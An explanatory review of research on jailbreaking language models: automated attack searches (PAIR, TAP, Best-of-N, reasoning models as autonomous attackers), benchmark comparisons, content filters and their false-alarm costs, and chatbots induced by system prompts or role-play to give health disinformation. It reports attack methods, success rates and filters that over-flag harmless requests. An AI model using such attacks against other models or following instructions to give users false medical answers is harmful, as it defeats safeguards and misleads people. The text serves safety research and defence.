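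TAP used GPT-4 both to guide the search and to judge whether an attack had succeeded, so it could find prompts that exploited GPT-4's mistakes as a judge. In Chao and colleagues' test of judges, GPT-4 counted 16% of failed attacks as successes. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the replies by hand and found qualitatively similar results, so such errors probably do not explain TAP's advantage over PAIR.

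Prompts in ordinary language pass a fluency check more easily than suffixes do. The filter that stopped nearly all GCG attacks reduced PAIR's success rate only from 88% to 81% on Vicuna and from 48% to 40% on GPT-4, though it cut the rate from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5.

An attacker model can also learn from past searches. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes 2025 work that used reinforcement learning to train "investigator" models, rewarding them for prompts that produced a chosen behaviour. Investigators with only a billion parameters successfully attacked much larger models.

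### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP put a good deal of scaffolding around the attacker model. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether a reasoning model could carry out attacks with only a set of instructions. Such a model can plan its attack in a draft that the target never sees.

The researchers used four attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) and nine targets. Each attacker's system prompt contained one of 70 harmful requests, suggestions for persuading the target, and advice on dealing with refusals. The conversation began with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns without human help. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation. They ran one conversation for each combination of attacker, target and request, for a total of 2,520 conversations and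 25,200 replies. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Their average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies.

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each request was tried in 36 conversations with 360 replies in total, and a single top-scoring reply counted as success, so the figure does not measure the chance that a given attacker will succeed against a given model. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most top scores, only 7.89% of individual replies received one.

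The results for each target are more useful to someone interested in a particular model. In these results, a request counts as a success if any of the four attackers obtained a top score.

| Target | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The attackers differed almost as much. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop once it had succeeded, sometimes because it identified the result as harmful and refused to continue. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

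In a control test, the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets. Even the most compliant target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply only 4% of the time, so the conversations clearly made a difference. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the requests, and only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. That is plausible, but they tested only one attacker without it, and Qwen3's poor results show that a reasoning model can fail too.

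The "autonomous" attackers also depended on detailed instructions. They failed when the system prompt contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and their persuasion tactics mostly followed the suggestions in the longer prompt. Flattery and attempts to build rapport appeared in 85% of their messages, educational or research framing in 69%, and hypothetical scenarios in 66%. Still, the study shows that one fixed set of instructions can replace a skilled person who adapts each conversation by hand.

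Hagendorff and colleagues also warn of "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining the safety training of other models. They tested one set of models at one time, so their data cannot establish such a trend. Defenses might also improve along with attackers, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly every attack.

### Repetition

The simplest search does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent a model versions of a plain request with random surface changes until a reply counted as harmful or they had made *N* attempts. For text, they shuffled letters inside words, changed capitals at random and altered some characters, while keeping the request readable. They made similar changes to pictures of text and to recorded speech.

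"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 HarmBench requests with up to 10,000 attempts each, and people checked every reply that the automated judge flagged. Even incomplete information could count as a success. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent once, unaltered, it succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini.

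No particular change to the prompt seems to be responsible for the attack's success. Successful and unsuccessful prompts did not differ in any obvious way, and when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time. The changes mainly provide variety. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of the same request repeated word for word. They worked even at temperature 0, where an identical prompt nearly always gets the same reply, though the success rate on text models was 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1.

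#### The power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts *N* roughly according to

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are positive constants for a given model and set of requests. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that still fail. The equation then means that each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the failures by about the same proportion.

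The overall failure rate falls more slowly than exponentially because requests differ in difficulty. For a single request with success probability $p$ per attempt, the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially with $N$. Across many requests, the easy ones succeed early, so the remaining failures are increasingly concentrated among the hard ones.

Suppose that 64 requests succeed once in 10 attempts on average, 32 once in 100, 16 once in 1,000, and so on, down to a single request that succeeds once in 10 million. Each group is ten times harder and half as large as the one before, for a total of 127 requests. The expected number still unanswered is:

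| Attempts per request | Requests still unanswered |
|---|---|
| 30 | 57 |
| 300 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 14 |
| 30,000 | 6 |
| 300,000 | 3 |
| 3 million | 1 |
| 30 million | 0.05 |

For most of the table, ten times as many attempts leave about half as many failures, even though every individual request follows an exponential. More generally, if $f(p)$ describes how success probabilities are distributed across requests, then

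$$1-\text{ASR}(N)=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

If $f(p)$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for very small *p*, the integral falls in proportion to $N^{-b}$ when *N* is large. The exponent *b* therefore depends on how many very hard requests the test set contains. Hughes and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of attempts each request took, and found that requests that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

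The last row of the table breaks the pattern because no harder requests remain to slow the decline. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that something similar happens in real tests. An earlier study reported that the power law gives way to an exponential at large *N*. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this change to the limited number of requests in the datasets, and also disputes that the ASR follows a clean power law at all.

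#### An extrapolation

Two published results are enough to estimate the constants for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ASR was 41% with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000, so $-\log(\text{ASR})$ fell from 0.892 to 0.248. Therefore

$$b=\frac{\log(0.892/0.248)}{\log(100)}\approx 0.277,\qquad a=0.892\times 100^{0.277}\approx 3.2$$

The curve through these points reaches 74% at about 5,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues put the number at 6,000, so the estimate is reasonable within the measured range. For 100,000 attempts, ten times more than they made, it gives

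$$-\log(\text{ASR})\approx 3.2\times 100{,}000^{-0.277}\approx 0.13,\qquad \text{ASR}\approx 88\%$$

Some evidence supports extrapolating the attack success rate (ASR) to ten times as many attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts on text models and predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions tended to be too low for models on which the attack eventually succeeded very often.

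Extrapolating much further is unreliable. The same curve reaches an attack success rate of 95% at about three million attempts and approaches 100% after that, but some requests may have no chance of succeeding, in which case the rate would level off. A test with 159 requests contains too few very hard ones to settle this. The curve also fails for very small numbers of attempts. It gives about 4% for one attempt, and Hughes and colleagues left the first five data points out of their fits.

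Hughes and colleagues removed the judge's false positives by hand, but the search had already stopped at each one, so it never made the remaining attempts at some requests. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to flatten. A forecast applies only to the requests, model and settings used to make it. A test set with more hard requests would have a different exponent.

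### The cost of each search

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they require from the target model. The query counts in the table below come from the experiments. The token counts are rough estimates of what the target reads and writes. They assume 60 tokens per GCG evaluation, 200-token prompts and 150-token replies for PAIR and TAP, 500-token messages in conversations, and 180 tokens per Best-of-N attempt.

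| Method | Queries per request | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, new suffix | 256,000 evaluations | 15 million |
| GCG, four existing suffixes | up to 4 | under 1,000 |
| PAIR on Vicuna 13B, when successful | 10 | 3,500 |
| TAP on GPT-4 | 29 | 10,000 |
| Reasoning model, one conversation | 10 | 55,000 |
| Best-of-N, 100 attempts | up to 100 | up to 18,000 |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 attempts | up to 10,000 | up to 1.8 million |

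GCG takes by far the most computation to attack one request, but its suffixes can be reused. Once somebody has found one that transfers, trying it on another request takes a single query. Conversations use many tokens because the target processes the whole exchange again at every turn. Over ten turns of 500-token messages, it processes about 50,000 tokens.

The estimates leave out the attacker and the judge. TAP calls the evaluator to check whether each prompt is on topic and again to score the reply, and a reasoning model may write a long hidden draft before each message. Even with calls to the attacker included, PAIR averaged 34 seconds and less than three cents per jailbreak on Vicuna in tests by Chao and colleagues. GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor and used 72 gigabytes of its memory. A Best-of-N run on GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and reached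 a 50% ASR.

Combining methods can reduce the number of queries without reducing the total number of tokens. When Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt with 100 examples before each Best-of-N attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74% attack success rate fell from 6,000 to 274. But the model had to process all the examples on every attempt, so if each example were longer than about 40 tokens, the 274 attempts would use more tokens than the 6,000 shorter ones.

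## How the attack families compare, and what defences change

Most published success rates come from papers that introduce an attack, and each paper uses its own models, requests and judge. Two larger studies ran many attacks under common rules. Xu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 attacks on ten models, and Chu and colleagues (2025) tried 17 on nine.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues used 200 HarmBench requests, set every model to a temperature of 0.1, and capped multi-turn attacks at 20 turns. GPT-4o scored the replies, Llama Guard provided a second check, and computer science students settled disagreements. The table gives each model's average attack success rate (ASR) over the 13 attacks, and the ASR of the attack that worked best on it.

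| Model | Released | Average ASR | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8% | 95.0% |
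| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9% | 91.0% |

Newer models have superseded all ten, so these figures are a poor guide to current products, but they are still useful for asking why some models resist better than others. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are much more robust, but the release dates don't fit that conclusion well. The most robust model came out in 2024, while Qwen3-235B, from 2025, did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that not all recent models are robust, and that size and stronger reasoning do not make a model safe. The main text also lists both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 17%, although Claude's individual results average 23.2%.

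The last column matters more than the average when an attacker can choose the method. For every model, at least one attack worked on 64% of requests or more. The average depends on which attacks the researchers included, so adding a few more weak ciphers would have made all ten models look safer.

#### Broad and narrow attacks

An attack's average over models can be just as misleading. LLM-Adaptive averaged about 58%, but it succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests for six of the models and on 5% or less for the other four. To measure this kind of unevenness, Xu and colleagues borrowed an index that economists use for market concentration. Add up an attack's success rates on all *N* models, and let $w_i$ be the fraction of that total that comes from model *i*. The index is the sum of the squared fractions:

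$$w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_N^2$$

With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10, and one that works on a single model scores 1. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, close to the 0.167 of an attack that works equally well on six models and never on the other four. ActorBreaker, which approaches the prohibited subject over several turns, scored 0.11. Its average success rate was similar to LLM-Adaptive's, at 61%, but its lowest rate on any model was 25%.

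ReNeLLM, which hides the request in another task, had the highest average success rate, 67%, and was the best attack on both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Best-of-N had the lowest average, 18%, far below the rates Hughes and colleagues reached with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Xu and colleagues used only about 29,000 tokens per request for Best-of-N in their test of token use.

#### Had the newer models seen the test?

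HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so Xu and colleagues repeated the attacks on nine of the models with new requests that overlapped little with the benchmark. They report that the gap between older and newer models shrank only from 40.2 to 36.0 percentage points. But they compared two older models with o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two most robust newer models. Averaging the published figures for all nine models gives a different result.

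| Models | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| Five newer models | 39.7% | 42.5% |
| Gap | 15.1 points | 5.9 points |

Success rates for individual attacks changed the most between HarmBench and the new requests when the target was Qwen2.5-Max. LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM both had a 0% success rate against it on HarmBench, but 74% and 66% on the new requests. The model could have learned to recognise HarmBench requests, but that can't fully explain the results, because ActorBreaker succeeded on 73% of the HarmBench requests against the same model.

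In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench. This lowered their average ASR by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests, so the models had learned to refuse more generally rather than just memorising the test. At 32.1% on HarmBench, they were still more vulnerable than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 19.8%. Exposure to the benchmark could therefore account for a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

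### The same attacks in another study

Chu and colleagues published detailed results for eight models in an earlier version of their study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024). They allowed up to 50 changes to each prompt and judged one reply to the resulting prompt, with exceptions for a few methods. They used GPT-4 as the judge, and its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on about 95% of 640 replies. Xu and colleagues' study includes four of the same attacks and two of the same models.

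| Attack | GPT-3.5: Chu | GPT-3.5: Xu | Llama 3 8B: Chu | Llama 3 8B: Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 100% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| GPTFuzzer (mutates known jailbreak prompts) | 85% | 93% | 31% | 23% |
| PAIR | 62% | 68% | 46% | 37% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 80% | 27% | 35% | 16% |

The first three attacks got similar results in both studies, but DrAttack did two to three times as well in Chu and colleagues' tests. The requests, judges and settings all differed, so the cause is unclear. A ten-point difference between two attacks in either study is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but LLM-Adaptive's lead on these two older models looks reliable.

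#### Results by type of content

Chu and colleagues also broke down their results by type of request. Their 160 questions include many that a model may legitimately answer, as Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out. For selected categories, the table gives average success rates over the eight models for the plain questions and for all the attacks.

| Category | Plain question | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
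| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% |
| Spreading disinformation | 8% | 47% |
| Privacy breach | 8% | 41% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 40% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% |

Attacks made models far more likely to produce hateful content and disinformation. In the last two categories, attacks lowered the success rate, because the models already answered most of the plain questions and the attacks triggered refusals or made the answers worse. Averaged over all 16 categories, the plain questions succeeded 41% of the time, more than Base64 (12%) or translation into Zulu (28%). The overall ranking of attacks therefore reflects both how well an attack gets past refusals and how well it avoids causing refusals or worse answers when the model would have answered the plain question.

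Success rates varied more between models than between content categories. Attacks elicited disinformation 72% of the time from GPT-3.5, 53% from GPT-4 and 15% from Llama 3.1 8B. For hateful content, the rates were 62%, 44% and 9%, respectively.

Commercial models can also change while researchers are testing them. The team repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. When OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new version in February 2024, every attack except PAIR became less successful, and the prompts copied from the internet lost most of their effect.

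### Attacks on a model behind a filter

Many published success rates above 90% measure a model without the filters it would have in a product. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how many attacks would also get past a filter. They combined five existing test sets, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic to see what the filters would block by mistake.

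The team ran ten attacks in all, on five open models and two versions of GPT-4, and checked prompts and replies with six filters. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B with three of the filters. The second column gives the attack success rate without a filter, as judged by GPT-4. The filter columns give the share of requests for which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Missed by OpenAI's moderation filter | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by o3 |
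|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoDAN (evolves known jailbreak prompts) | 98% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 29% | 26% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon (disguises the request as a coding task) | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% |

The share of requests that a filter misses is not a success rate, because the model may have refused some of them. If *a* is the success rate without a filter and *p* the share missed, the share *s* that both succeeded and got past the filter must satisfy

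$$\max(0,\,a+p-1)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(a,\,p)$$

TAP's 98% rate therefore falls to between 6% and 8% with Llama Guard, and to between 26% and 28% with OpenAI's moderation filter. CodeChameleon's rate with OpenAI's filter could be anywhere from 6% to 42%. A good filter clearly made a large difference for the attacks with the highest published rates.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. This holds even without Prompt Guard, one of the six filters, whose detections are uninformative because it also flagged all the harmless requests. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed no more than about 9% of requests for any combination of attack and model.

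The larger limitation is that the team ran the attacks as published. TAP and PAIR search for prompts that a model will answer, but they don't favour prompts that look harmless to a filter. An attacker facing a filtered product would learn from its blocks and change the prompt. The results therefore show how well existing attacks work against filters they were not designed to beat, while the published 90% rates are for models without filters.

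#### Several filters at once

Developers can also combine defences. Chu and colleagues tested their attacks against eight defences: a safety reminder in the system prompt, a fluency filter, a method that checks the prompt with parts erased, OpenAI's moderation filter, Prompt Guard and three versions of Llama Guard. Together, the eight reduced LLM-Adaptive's average success rate from 85% to 0%. Attacks that start from known jailbreak prompts, as LLM-Adaptive does, tended to fail completely because their prompts resemble one another.

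Attacks that write a new prompt for each request held up better. PAIR's average rate fell from 61% to 17%, TAP's from 64% to 19%, and DrAttack's from 62% to 34%. If the eight defences had made their mistakes independently, PAIR's rate should have fallen to about 5%. This comes from multiplying the shares of successes that each defence left when used alone:

$$0.61\times\frac{0.53}{0.61}\times\frac{0.33}{0.61}\times\cdots\times\frac{0.32}{0.61}\approx 0.05$$

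The actual rate was more than three times as high, so the defences tended to miss the same prompts. Another filter of the same kind will probably help less than its results when tested alone suggest.

### Defences and their costs

Defences can act before, during or after the writing of a reply. Xu and colleagues compared five of them, one at a time, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the share of an attack's successes that each defence removed. If α is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it, this share is

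$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

The table averages the published results over the 13 attacks. The costs are per request.

| Defence | Successes removed: Mistral | Successes removed: Llama | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard (classifies a model's activations on reading the prompt) | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| Circuit breakers (extra training) | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |
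| Llama Guard (separate classifier) | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Self-reminder (added to the system prompt) | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |
| Aligner (second model rewrites the reply) | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |

The self-reminder is the easiest defence to add, but its effect depends on the model's safety training. It removed 96% of LLM-Adaptive's successes on Llama but only 16% on Mistral, which had much weaker safety training. Aligner was the slowest of the five defences and among the least effective, and it also made some correct answers worse.

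Multi-turn attacks remained difficult for most defences to stop. On Mistral, Hidden State Guard reduced ActorBreaker's successes by about a third and Llama Guard by just over a fifth. Circuit breakers reduced them by 63% on Mistral but only 24% on Llama.

#### Reasoning about the rules

A developer can train the model to reason through its safety rules before it answers, instead of adding a separate check. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment and used it for o1-mini. The reasoning can help the model recognise a prohibited request presented as a story or a programming exercise, whereas a model that refuses without reasoning may react only to familiar words. The drawback is that users wait longer, because the model has to write out its reasoning for every request that might need it.

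Xu and colleagues think this method helped make o1-mini the most robust model in their tests. That is plausible, but they did not test o1-mini without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly as robust with other training methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had filters running behind the interfaces the team used. Reasoning also did not reliably stop the harder attacks, as ReNeLLM succeeded on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini and ActorBreaker on 53%. Xu and colleagues also warn that a capable model can reason its way around its rules.

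#### The cost of false alarms

Xu and colleagues checked whether the defences made the models worse at tasks such as arithmetic, logic and calculus. Filters had almost no effect on these tasks, but a calculus problem looks nothing like a harmful request. Xin and colleagues' paired requests are a harder test, because the harmless requests share many words with the harmful ones. The table gives the results for requests made without an attack. The times are averages for checking one multi-turn attack.

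| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 41 s |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |

Llama Guard gave the best balance. The reasoning model o3 caught slightly more harmful requests, but it flagged more than twice as many harmless ones, took much longer and cost about one cent per check. Prompt Guard's result calls for some caution because in Chu and colleagues' tests it let through most of the prompts written by PAIR. The two teams had probably set it up differently.

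Filters wrongly flagged requests such as one for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party, and one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed. A teacher or historian could easily ask for either.

Small error rates matter because most users have no harmful intent. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A filter that blocks 96% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones would block 96 harmful requests and 5,994 harmless ones, so only one or two blocks in a hundred would be justified. The real proportion should be higher, since most ordinary requests are much further from harmful topics than Xin and colleagues' examples. But a company with millions of users would still notice a false-alarm rate of a fraction of one percent.

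Combining filters increases false refusals. If a product blocked every request that OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard or o3 flagged, it would refuse between 14% and 25% of these harmless requests, depending on how much the three filters' mistakes overlapped. A developer can lower the rate by making each filter less sensitive, but the filters would then miss more attacks.

#### Classifiers for a few serious harms

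One way to limit false alarms is to build strong classifiers for only a few subjects. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations for harmful requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that only one attack on them fully succeeded in more than 3,700 hours of attempts by people. The classifiers are meant mainly to stop less skilled attackers with limited time and few queries.

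Automated attacks have also beaten the strongest deployed classifiers.

#### Monitoring across many requests

Because no classifier is perfect, UK AISI recommends that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A filter that checks each message separately may block 999 versions of a question and let the thousandth through, even though the earlier blocks made it obvious that something was wrong. A system that connects the requests can limit or ban the account before the attacker succeeds.

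This should work best against searches that produce many blocked prompts, such as Best-of-N, and less well against a role-play prompt that works the first time. An attacker could also spread a search over many accounts. To link them, the company would have to keep and analyse more of its users' conversations. None of this protects an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer.

### How long it takes an expert

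An attack success rate measures how often a fixed method works. Companies also want to know how much work a determined expert who is free to change methods would need to break a model. AISI has tested models from most of the leading companies this way. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that his team had broken every model it had tested.

However, the effort required had increased. The team took about ten minutes to break one model, using a publicly known attack. A model released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* similarly summarises AISI's first trends report, saying the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

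These times are for universal jailbreaks, which let a user repeatedly get accurate harmful information over a long task. Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the team's skill and on whether a known attack works. The team was also improving its methods over the same period, so the later model may have improved more than the times suggest.

The results varied widely even among models of the same generation:

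| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training, more than to models becoming more intelligent. His evidence includes a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan. Models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to resist attacks slightly better, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-235B, a recent model, was easy to attack.

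Open-weight models had improved much less, since an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

### What this means for false and toxic content

The contrast between five hours and ten minutes is the most relevant result for the rest of this subject. It came from one model, and it doesn't give a separate time for disinformation or abuse, because "other harmful requests" covers many things. But companies have put their strongest defences around a narrow set of biological requests, which usually excludes false and toxic content. So even an accurate headline about a model resisting experts for hours may not indicate how easily the same model will write a racist joke.

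Ordinary refusal training covers false and toxic content. In Chu and colleagues' tests, models rarely answered plain requests for hateful content or disinformation, and attacks on the hate category succeeded only slightly more often than those on terrorist content. But false and toxic content mostly lacks the additional specialised classifiers that greatly slowed attempts to elicit help with biological misuse.

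That layer would be harder to build for some of this content than for biological misuse. A classifier can learn to recognise slurs and threats, but these also appear in history lessons, novels and complaints by the people they target. A false news story may contain no suspicious words, and a request for an invented one could also come from a novelist.

Attackers also need different amounts of output. A universal jailbreak matters for a long technical project because the user needs dozens of correct answers. One abusive paragraph or picture can hurt its target as soon as somebody posts it, so an unreliable attack that works once may be enough, and it leaves little for a monitoring system to find. Somebody running a disinformation campaign would usually want hundreds of articles or posts, which requires a more dependable method and many similar requests, so the company is more likely to notice.

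## Getting models to produce false content

A chatbot can give false information because the user's question contains a falsehood, because the user asks for one, or because the company running the chatbot has instructed it to answer falsely. Suppose a hoax about Denmark banning custard is spreading. One user believes it and asks a cooking assistant why the Danes did it, and the assistant invents a reason. Another user knows it is a hoax and asks the assistant for a news report of the ban to post online. The operator of a rival assistant has written a system prompt that makes it tell everyone custard cures colds, including a user with a cold who asks what to eat.

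The first user mainly misleads himself, while the hoaxer wants to mislead his readers. The person with the cold cannot see the system prompt and has no reason to suspect it. Not all of these are jailbreaks. A question with a false premise doesn't need to get past a refusal, and an assistant that writes the news report when first asked has produced disinformation without a jailbreak.

### Why falsity is hard to filter

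Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 sorts requests into categories of harm, including defamation and elections. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* that many requests for misinformation fit none of these categories well. One of their examples asks for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration. The request contains little wording that a filter could flag, and you would have to check the employment statistics to know that the claim is false.

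The facts may also be too new to check against training data. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives an example. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. A model trained before June had no information about the attack, so a chatbot had to search the web, where it could find both versions. NPR also cites a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Experts still dispute other claims, and a filter that enforced the majority view would also block a minority view that later proved right.

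People also have good reasons to ask for false statements. A debating coach needs the best case for a position she rejects, a novelist needs a quack doctor to sound sure of himself, and a fact-checker has to state a hoax before refuting it. But anyone can copy the quack's speech and post it as medical advice.

Khan and colleagues tried checking claims before the model wrote about them. Their program turned each request into a search query, fetched five web documents and had a language model decide whether the documents supported the claim. This reduced the rate of false articles by up to 53%. However, the model wrote considerably fewer articles about true claims, because the check tended to treat unconfirmed claims as false.

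*Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found the same fault in systems that check the assumptions behind a question. Most real questions rest on true assumptions, so a checker with even a modest error rate can flag more good questions than bad ones, as can happen with safety filters.

### System prompts that order false answers

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, turned five models into health advisers that gave wrong answers. They used the programming interfaces that companies build products with, which let the customer write the system prompt. Their system prompt told the model to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. They asked each model ten health questions, repeating each question once.

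Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 (40%). The false claims included that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Claude's 40% is a rough figure because each model received only ten different questions, but the difference between Claude and the other four is large.

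Models learn to give a system prompt more authority than a user's message, and most products depend on this. A bank, for example, can use the system prompt to restrict its assistant to banking. But a system prompt can also instruct a model to give wrong medical advice, and the model has to refuse that instruction. Filtering the user's message can't prevent this, because the user has asked an ordinary question.

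The team therefore recommends screening the model's output. Screening should be easier for health claims than for recent news, because the facts about HIV are well documented. The team also found that it could build a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, so the attack does not require access to a programming interface.

### Requests for health disinformation

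In a follow-up, the same research group tested what medical disinformation ordinary users could get from six consumer chatbots (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). Between 27 and 30 November 2025, they sent each chatbot 90 prompts covering six false claims, such as that sunscreen causes cancer. Thirty prompts asked for disinformation directly, thirty gave the chatbot a character to play and thirty used a fictional setting.

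The team sent each prompt once, in a new conversation with default settings. Two reviewers counted a reply as disinformation only if it presented the false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. They agreed on every reply.

| Platform and model | Direct (of 30) | Character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
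| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

Gemini produced no disinformation when asked directly but produced it for 58 of the 60 indirect requests. In a test with only direct requests, it would have appeared as safe as ChatGPT and Claude. Indirect requests did not always work better, since Grok was less likely to produce disinformation when playing a character than when asked directly.

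ChatGPT and Copilot both run on OpenAI models, but one produced no disinformation and the other produced it two times out of three. Differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may account for some of this gap, but it also suggests that a platform's own instructions and filters matter a great deal.

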